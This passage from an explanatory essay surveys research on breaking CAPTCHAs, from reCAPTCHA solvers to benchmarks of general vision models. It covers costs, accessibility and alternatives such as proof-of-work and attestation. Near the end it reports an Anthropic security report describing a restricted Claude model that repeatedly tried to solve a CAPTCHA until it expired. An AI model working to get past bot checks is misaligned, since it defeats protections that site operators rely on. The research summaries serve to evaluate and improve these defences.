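The same method solved 83.5% of 200 challenges from Facebook's picture CAPTCHA. Facebook filled its grids with unrelated pictures, while reCAPTCHA put several kinds of food together, which made the wrong pictures harder to rule out. Facebook's pictures were also available at a higher resolution.

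The risk analysis behind the checkbox was also weak. Google used a tracking cookie, a small file that let it recognize a browser between visits. Once the cookie was several days old, a visitor could pass with a single click, even if nobody had browsed with it. The researchers' program passed more than 50,000 checkboxes a day from one internet address. After they reported this, Google changed the risk analysis, stopped accepting partly wrong answers and removed the sample picture.

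### One photograph in tiles

By 2019 reCAPTCHA was using more complex everyday scenes, and in many challenges the target object stretched across several tiles. Hossen, Tu and colleagues first tried the older approach of recognizing each tile separately in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021). Four commercial recognition services solved between 19% and 47% of live challenges, and a neural network they had trained on more than 98,000 images solved 21%. All five failed mostly on tiles that held only a small part of the target or several objects.

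The team then used an object detector, a network that names each object it finds and draws a box around it. Their program selected every tile that the box touched. It solved 656 of 788 live challenges (83.25%) in an average of 19.93 seconds, including deliberate pauses between clicks. It solved 84.74% of the ordinary challenges, where the visitor selects tiles once, in an average of 17.47 seconds. It solved 71.26% of a newer kind, where a new picture replaces each one the visitor clicks, in an average of 43.53 seconds.

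Locating objects accounted for only part of the improvement. Three commercial detection services, which also draw boxes around objects, solved between 31% and 38% of challenges. Hossen and colleagues trained their detector on the 19 kinds of object in reCAPTCHA, the five most common of which made up over 75% of the challenges they collected. The best results came from combining object detection with training on the right kinds of object. Each comparison used only 100 challenges, but the gap between 47% and 83% is far too large to be due to chance.

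An object detector locates and identifies objects in one step, as the one-step text solvers did with characters. Splitting the photograph into tiles made the task harder for programs that classified each tile separately, but gave little protection against a program that processed the whole picture.

Google also seems to have used adversarial perturbations. Hossen and colleagues found 52 very noisy pictures among 1,048, and suspected but could not confirm that some were perturbed this way. Their original detector found 114 of the 203 target objects in these pictures. Retraining it on artificially blurred and noisy images raised this to 149, and adding 500 noisy pictures from reCAPTCHA raised it to 167. This fits what Ye and colleagues had predicted in 2018.

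The other checks made more difference than the noise. When the team ran its solver through a common browser-automation program, reCAPTCHA rejected many answers that appeared to be correct, and the success rate fell to 32%. Google also gave this browser more of the slow click challenges and more noisy pictures, so rejected answers caused only part of the fall. The security level, which website owners can choose, had almost no effect. The solver passed 82% of 50 challenges on the easiest setting and 84% of 50 on the strictest.

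Hossen and colleagues reported their attack to Google in August 2019, and it still worked in March 2020. They also sent 500 challenges to each of five services that employ people to solve CAPTCHAs. The services solved between 67% and 98% of the challenges. Three were more accurate than the program, but the fastest took 73 seconds per challenge.

### What a 100% success rate means

Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported that their program solved 100% of reCAPTCHA's picture challenges, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier work. The paper cites Hossen and colleagues' study but leaves their 83% out of the comparison. The percentages also measure different things. Sivakorn and Hossen counted the share of individual challenges their programs passed, while Plesner and colleagues counted a run as a success if reCAPTCHA eventually let the program through, however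 many challenges that took.

| Study | What the program faced | Result | Average time per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakorn and colleagues | 2,235 challenges with nine separate photographs | 70.78% of challenges solved | 19.2 seconds |
| Hossen and colleagues | 788 challenges, most of the select-once kind | 83.25% of challenges solved | 19.93 seconds |
| Plesner and colleagues | 50 to 100 runs in each condition, with separate photographs and tiles | Every run passed in the best condition, after a median of two challenges | Not reported |

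The Zurich group further trained an existing recognition network on about 14,000 labeled images. The zero-shot approach in *Robot Visions* (2026) omits this step. The Zurich network put 82.4% of test photographs in the right one of 13 categories. For tiled pictures, the group used a detector that already knew nine of the 13 categories. The program could skip challenges about the other four and wait for new ones, so it could get a perfect score without recognizing everything.

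The number of challenges before a pass depended heavily on evidence other than the pictures. The program needed 8.38 challenges on average with a blank browser, and 2.71 with a real user's cookies and browsing history. The recognition software was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from reCAPTCHA's assessment of the browser. In an early condition where every attempt came from the same internet address, the program passed about 20 times, then failed roughly 200 more challenges before the group gave up. The 100% success rate therefore applies only to conditions in which reCAPTCHA did not link the attempts to each other.

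Plesner and colleagues also had a person solve challenges in the same setup. This person needed 3.50 challenges on average and never fewer than two, so reCAPTCHA often asks for another challenge even after a good answer. The program averaged 2.71, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Only one person took part, and reCAPTCHA mostly gave them the grids with replacement pictures, while the program mostly got the other two kinds. The result is weak evidence that programs do better than people, but it suggests that the pictures were no longer much of an obstacle to programs.

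In October 2018 Google launched reCAPTCHA version 3, which sets no challenge. It gives the website a score for each visitor, and the site decides what to do with suspicious ones. According to Plesner and colleagues, sites often fall back on the version 2 pictures for visitors who score badly, so the picture grids still matter to people with little browsing history.

### People and programs compared

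The best measurements of how people handle these tests come from Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*. They inspected 200 popular websites, mostly by trying to create accounts, and found reCAPTCHA on 68 and distorted text on 14. They then recruited 1,400 people on Mechanical Turk, who solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs. Half of the 1,000 participants in the main study knew it was about CAPTCHAs, and the other half thought they were testing account-creation forms.

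The table compares the results of Searles and colleagues with the best attacks they found in the literature. They ran no solvers, so the figures for programs come from other studies, which used different images and conditions. hCaptcha, a competitor of reCAPTCHA, also uses pictures. Geetest asks visitors to slide a puzzle piece into place, and Arkose Labs gives them small games, such as turning an object the right way up.

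| Type | People's time (seconds) | People's accuracy | Programs' time (seconds) | Programs' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose games | 18–42 | not available | not available | not available |

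Searles and colleagues concluded that programs can beat people on both speed and accuracy across all these types, but several rows of the table do not support so broad a claim. The table has no results for programs on Arkose, and on reCAPTCHA's pictures the program's time falls within the range for people.

The checkbox row is misleading. Hardly anyone can get a checkbox wrong, and the 71% and 85% match the shares of participants to whom Google showed only the checkbox on the strict and easy settings, so these figures seem to measure how often Google trusted a person rather than how often the person succeeded. The 100% for programs comes from Sivakorn's study, in which the program exploited a weakness that Google later fixed.

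The distorted-text row combines the accuracy of one program with the speed of another. The 99.8% is Google's result on reCAPTCHA, but the participants read three other styles, one with moving letters. Human accuracy here means agreement between participants, as in the 2010 study of human solvers. Ignoring capitalization raised agreement from 50–84% to 73–93%. People probably read the text better than the table suggests, but still well short of 99.8%.

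The row for reCAPTCHA's pictures gives the fairest comparison, because the people and the program both faced live challenges from the same service. The program's figures match Hossen's results for ordinary challenges and leave out the newer kind, on which the program took more than 40 seconds and solved 71%. Including those would lower its accuracy to 83%, still about the same as the 81% for people. At these rates, the answers to the pictures are almost no help in telling people from programs.

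The new design saved people time on average. Google doesn't tell a website which visitors saw pictures, so Searles and colleagues assumed that the slowest visitors had. If a checkbox takes about four seconds and a picture challenge about 20, the average visitor spends roughly six seconds on the easy setting and nine on the strict one, compared with nine to 15 for distorted text. Visitors whom Google trusts save time, but the rest spend longer than they would have on text.

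These times also leave out people who gave up. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 participants quit before the end, even though they were being paid. Those who thought they were creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs.

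## General vision models and CAPTCHAs, 2025 to 2026

For about twenty years, changing a CAPTCHA could make attackers do new work, because every working text solver needed information specific to the scheme it attacked, such as a word list, a table of pixel counts or a few hundred labeled images. Vision-language models, which are general AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text, don't need this information.

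A general vision model divides an image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. It processes these lists together with the words of the question, so any square can affect how it interprets the others, and then writes its answer piece by piece. The squares don't line up with the letters, so one may hold the end of an "r" and the start of an "n". The model can read because its makers trained it on huge collections of images and text, which also taught it to recognize buses, bicycles and traffic lights. The one-step networks of the 2010s had already removed the separate segmentation stage. General models also removed the need to label examples and retrain for each new CAPTCHA scheme, so attacking a new one now takes little extra work.

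General vision models are slow and fairly expensive. According to a September 2026 study quoted in Schneier's *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (2026), a general model spends as much time and computing on the hundredth puzzle of a kind as on the first. Specialized detectors answer in milliseconds but recognize only the categories they were trained on. The study also found that adversarial perturbations aimed at one detector cut its accuracy to 0% but did not affect the general model.

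### Text

The clearest results on text come from *HLL* (Humanity's Last Line of Verification), a June 2026 benchmark by Song, Su and colleagues. They ran eight general models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, one of which asked for a short code shown in an image. The models saw each test on a plain page and on a page cluttered with other content.

| Model | Text, plain page | Text, cluttered page | Average of all ten kinds, plain page |
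|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 35.4% |
| Grok 4 | 97.75% | 100% | 58.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.5% | 74.5% | 20.2% |
| Qwen-Max | 55.75% | 73.75% | 9.4% |
| GLM-5V | 42.25% | 77.75% | 16.2% |

Text was the easiest of the ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Even the worst score was more than 40 times the 1% standard, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every code although it failed most of the other tests. The weaker models' scores are probably imprecise, since clutter appeared to help Qwen-Max and GLM-5V when it should not have. Song and colleagues also made their own images and had no people take the test, so the perfect scores may not carry over to the most crowded schemes, which people also read badly.

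Text can still defeat general models if it is hidden rather than distorted. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes a test whose letters appear only through motion. Each frame looks like random speckle, but people can see the word because some of the speckle moves differently. People read all ten examples, while six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, read none.

In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) hid English words in ordinary scenes, so that the shapes in a landscape, for example, also spell a word. People found the word 83% of the time, while the best of 11 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, found it 8% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they had to describe the image while people answered a direct question. When three of the models answered the same questions as people, on a mix of 12 kinds of hidden figure, they averaged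 26% and people averaged 67%.

Both studies found wide gaps between people and programs, but they tested only general models, not programs written for a particular scheme. A fairly simple program was enough to beat Megaupload's CAPTCHA, which used broken letters and relied on a similar human ability.

### Eighteen kinds of puzzle

Most current CAPTCHAs are not text-based, and general models perform much less evenly on these than on text. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, one of them in two settings, on 378 puzzles of 18 kinds, taken from real services and synthetic copies. None of the puzzles involved reading distorted text. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 (November 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

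On average the models solved 42% of puzzles on the first attempt, and GPT-5 solved 59%. Clearer instructions raised these figures by only about a point. Wang and colleagues called a kind of puzzle broken if the models averaged more than 40%, since a solver with a 40% success rate has a 78% chance of passing within three tries (1 − 0.6³). Eleven of the 18 kinds passed this threshold, including picking out the pictures of a named animal, choosing the photographs that show a given object, and following a path to its end. They also counted a twelfth kind, clicking a named shape, as broken because it came close.

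Models averaged below 20% on the other six. These required the solver to click icons in a set order, put a dot at the end of a path, click the largest region, turn an object to match a direction, add up dice, or select every tile that holds part of an object. The models often interpreted the task correctly but couldn't carry it out precisely. GPT-5 described the right way to trace a car's route, then put its dot about 700 pixels from the end. It also explained correctly that only the top faces of the dice count, but answered 92 when the total was 69. Wang and colleagues also list consistency across frames among the hard features, but all their puzzles were still images, so that finding is about combining several panels of one picture.

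According to the abstract, models solve the easy kinds "at human-like cost and latency". The latency claim is fair, since models take tens of seconds per puzzle. The cost claim is more doubtful, because Wang and colleagues estimate that a correct answer costs less than 10 cents for the broken kinds, while services that employ people charge about 0.5 to 2 cents.

These prices also affect what counts as a break, because Microsoft set its 0.01% limit on the assumption that automatic attempts cost almost nothing compared with paying a person. GPT-5 cost a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments, of output. If an attempt costs a cent and a person charges two, the program has to succeed half the time to break even. A 40% threshold is therefore more reasonable for these models than it looks beside the old 1% standard, but it will not stay reasonable if prices keep falling. At a hundredth of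 the price, the break-even rate in this example drops to 0.5%, and GPT-5 already solved between 10% and 30% of the CAPTCHAs in four of the six hard kinds.

### How long the hard puzzles stayed hard

*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) tested GPT-5.4 (released in March 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) and the older Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) on newly built puzzles of the same kinds, 200 of each. Two people also solved the same puzzles. The table shows results for the best of the three models beside GPT-5's results in COGNITION.

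| Puzzle | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Best general model in CaptchaArena | People in CaptchaArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a dot at the end of a path | 15% | 88.5% (GPT-5.4) | 100% |
| Click icons in order | 10% | 81.5% (GPT-5.4) | 97.5% |
| Turn an object to match | 0% | 70% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 100% |
| Click the largest region | 20% | 37.5% (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 97.5% |
| Add up dice | 0% | 22.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 83% |
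| Select tiles with part of an object | 30% | 12.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 73.5% |

Models broke three of the six hard kinds of CAPTCHA within nine months. The two studies used different images, and COGNITION had only 10 or 11 puzzles of some kinds, so small differences between their results mean little. With 11 dice puzzles, for example, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 24%. The changes in the first three rows of the table are much too large to be due to chance.

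The bottom row resembles reCAPTCHA's tiled photographs, on which general models were still far behind specially trained detectors, though people also failed a quarter of these puzzles. On the ordinary grid of nine pictures, people scored 65.5%, GPT-5.4 64% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 62.5%, so accuracy there no longer distinguishes people from these two models.

Results also depend a great deal on a puzzle's design. GPT-5.4 clicked icons in the right order 81.5% of the time in CaptchaArena but 25% of the time in HLL, although the two tasks are nearly the same in principle. A low score on one version is therefore weak evidence that this type of puzzle is safe.

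The newest OpenAI and Google models in any of these benchmarks are GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026. The benchmarks don't cover the stronger models released since. According to Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, an Anthropic security report from September 2026 includes a transcript in which a restricted Claude model tried to find the shape that didn't match the others. It kept going back over the same images until the challenge expired. The model was apparently Mythos 5, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) names in connection with the same report. A single transcript can't give a failure rate, but it suggests that a time limit can matter as much as the picture.

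### Interactive tests

Many designers now want interactive puzzles, which visitors solve by dragging, counting or watching something move. Wang and colleagues tried this on the animal puzzle, which GPT-5 had solved more than 95% of the time. In their version, the visitor clicks every visible eye of the animal, so a solver has to click precisely and work out whether the animal shows one eye or two. The success rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all fell to 0%.

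Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 23% and Qwen3-VL 20%, and an attacker can choose whichever model does best. Wang and colleagues write that clicking on eyes comes naturally to people. This is plausible, but they did not test it with people.

In Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, published in February 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved all of the older animal puzzles and 80% to 90% of the older puzzles that involved completing a row in a grid. The team then designed 27 new kinds of puzzle, including jigsaws with moving pieces, folded boxes and shapes hidden behind others.

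| Solver | Share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| People with a computing background | 98.8% |
| People without one | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.9% |

Part of the gap exists because the team kept a type of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of the trial examples and people solved more than 90%. The other models were not used in the selection, and most of them did even worse, so the gap is real, though it may be narrower for a model with different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 attempted only 135 of the 519 puzzles and solved eight, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%.

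For now, cost favors the CAPTCHA designer. GPT-5.2 cost $3,122 for those 135 attempts, or about $390 for each puzzle it solved. Gemini 3 Flash is the better choice for an attacker, but at roughly 40 cents per solved puzzle it still costs at least 20 times what a person would charge.

Some of the failures had little to do with vision. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a hint about how each kind of puzzle worked, its overall score rose only from 3.2% to 6.4%, but its score on a puzzle that involved clicking red dots as they appeared rose from 15% to 100%. A website can't keep how a public puzzle works secret for long. All six models failed on 11 of the 27 kinds, which are better candidates for keeping bots out.

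The main objection to interactive tests is the burden they put on people. The 98.8% figure comes from regular computer users with a technical background. Among eight people without one, the oldest, in their eighties, solved 67%. One kind of puzzle took the technical group two minutes on average. Some of the motion puzzles load as much as 9 megabytes of images, which is slow on a poor connection. The hidden-figure test that Pu and colleagues built, with nine images to choose from, did worse. People solved 66% of the 16 challenges, and three models averaged 21%.

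A blind visitor can't do any of these puzzles, and someone with a tremor may not be able to do the ones that need precise dragging. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both acknowledge this and recommend alternatives for disabled users. But programs can attempt the alternatives too, and an attacker will choose the easiest test. A spoken version, for instance, gives less protection as speech recognition improves.

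Designers will probably also have to keep replacing these puzzles, and they currently seem to favor ones based on motion. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) proposes a CAPTCHA that depends on motion entirely. Replacing a text scheme used to create new work for attackers, but replacing a puzzle that general models have learned to solve creates work only for the designer, unless the new puzzle happens to exploit another weakness in the models.

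### Judging behavior

Google's checkbox already uses visitors' behavior as evidence, and HLL measured how much checking behavior can add when a program knows the answer. For eight of HLL's ten kinds of test, Song and colleagues also checked the record of clicks and drags, and rejected a correct answer if the record didn't fit how a person would normally solve the puzzle.

| Model | Correct answer is enough | Record of actions must also fit |
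|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |

These large drops changed the order of the models. Claude Opus 4.6, the best solver by a wide margin, fell behind the other two. But even at the lowest of the three rates, a program would get in about once in four tries. HLL also has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how many people the same check would reject. That number matters more here than for a puzzle, because a person rejected by the check gave the right answer and can't know what went wrong.

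People who navigate by keyboard, screen reader or switch device make few or no mouse movements, so a system that checks for mouse activity may mistake them for programs. Sites can reduce such errors by collecting more evidence, such as cookies and browsing history, but this means tracking people before letting them in. It also penalizes anyone who blocks tracking, as reCAPTCHA did with blank browsers.

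Behavior checks also break von Ahn and colleagues' rule against relying on secrets for security, because they work only if attackers don't know what the site looks for or can't copy it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs learned to imitate human patterns of interaction. The general models in HLL had to find the answer, and a program that also practiced the movements would presumably do better.

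Behavior checks also stop programs acting for a person, and Song and colleagues wrote their benchmark with such assistants in mind. A site may not want to turn away an assistant that a customer sends to buy a ticket. In that case, whether the visitor is a human or a program is the wrong thing to check.

### Computational puzzles

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes the premise of the test as economic, because it gives visitors a task that takes a person little effort and software a lot. A computational puzzle gives the work to the visitor's computer instead of the person. The site sends a random code, and the browser has to find a number that produces a result starting with, say, 20 binary zeros when a standard scrambling function combines it with the code. About one number in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, works, and there is no known shortcut, so the browser tries one after another. The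 site checks the answer with a single calculation.

The visitor has nothing to see, hear or type, so this suits many disabled users better than any picture test. The site also doesn't need to know anything about the visitor.

The puzzle costs an attacker too little. Suppose a laptop tries a million numbers a second and solves the puzzle in about one second. A bot that wants a million accounts then needs a million seconds, or 278 hours, of computing time. If an attacker can rent that for five cents an hour, the million accounts cost $14, or about a thousandth of a cent each. Paying people to solve ordinary CAPTCHAs would cost at least 350 times as much. To cost as much as the cheapest human solvers, who charge half a cent, the puzzle would have to keep a visitor's laptop busy for six minutes. It would take longer on an old phone, and an attacker can buy faster hardware than visitors have.

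A puzzle that people will tolerate can't protect anything worth more than a tiny fraction of a cent. It makes more sense against bulk copying of web pages than against fake accounts, because a copying program makes millions of requests that are each worth almost nothing.

### Attestation

The remaining proposal is to stop testing visitors and have a third party vouch for them. In device attestation, a chip in the phone or computer signs a statement that the hardware is genuine and the software unmodified. The website checks the signature against the manufacturer's key. Visitors have nothing to solve, so better AI models don't directly weaken this method.

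Device attestation doesn't show who is using the device. A program can operate a genuine phone, and an attacker can buy a cabinet full of them. Having to buy phones raises the attacker's costs if the site can limit how many accounts each phone opens. To enforce that limit, someone has to recognize the phone when it returns, which is a form of tracking. Cryptography can reduce this tracking. The company that vouches for the device can issue it a limited number of tokens and sign them without seeing them, so that neither the company nor the website can link a token to a particular visit.

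Cryptography doesn't help decide which devices count. A few large manufacturers would decide who gets in, and people with old phones, unusual operating systems or software they have modified themselves may be unable to prove anything. Some disabled users can't use their devices without modified software.

Identity attestation instead relies on a government, bank or company to check who someone is and give them a credential to show to websites. Of these proposals, only this one could limit each person to one account. But it excludes people without the right documents, and anonymity depends on how carefully the system separates the identity check from the website visit. People who need to write anonymously have the most to lose if that separation fails. People with valid credentials can also rent them to spammers, who already pay workers to solve CAPTCHAs.
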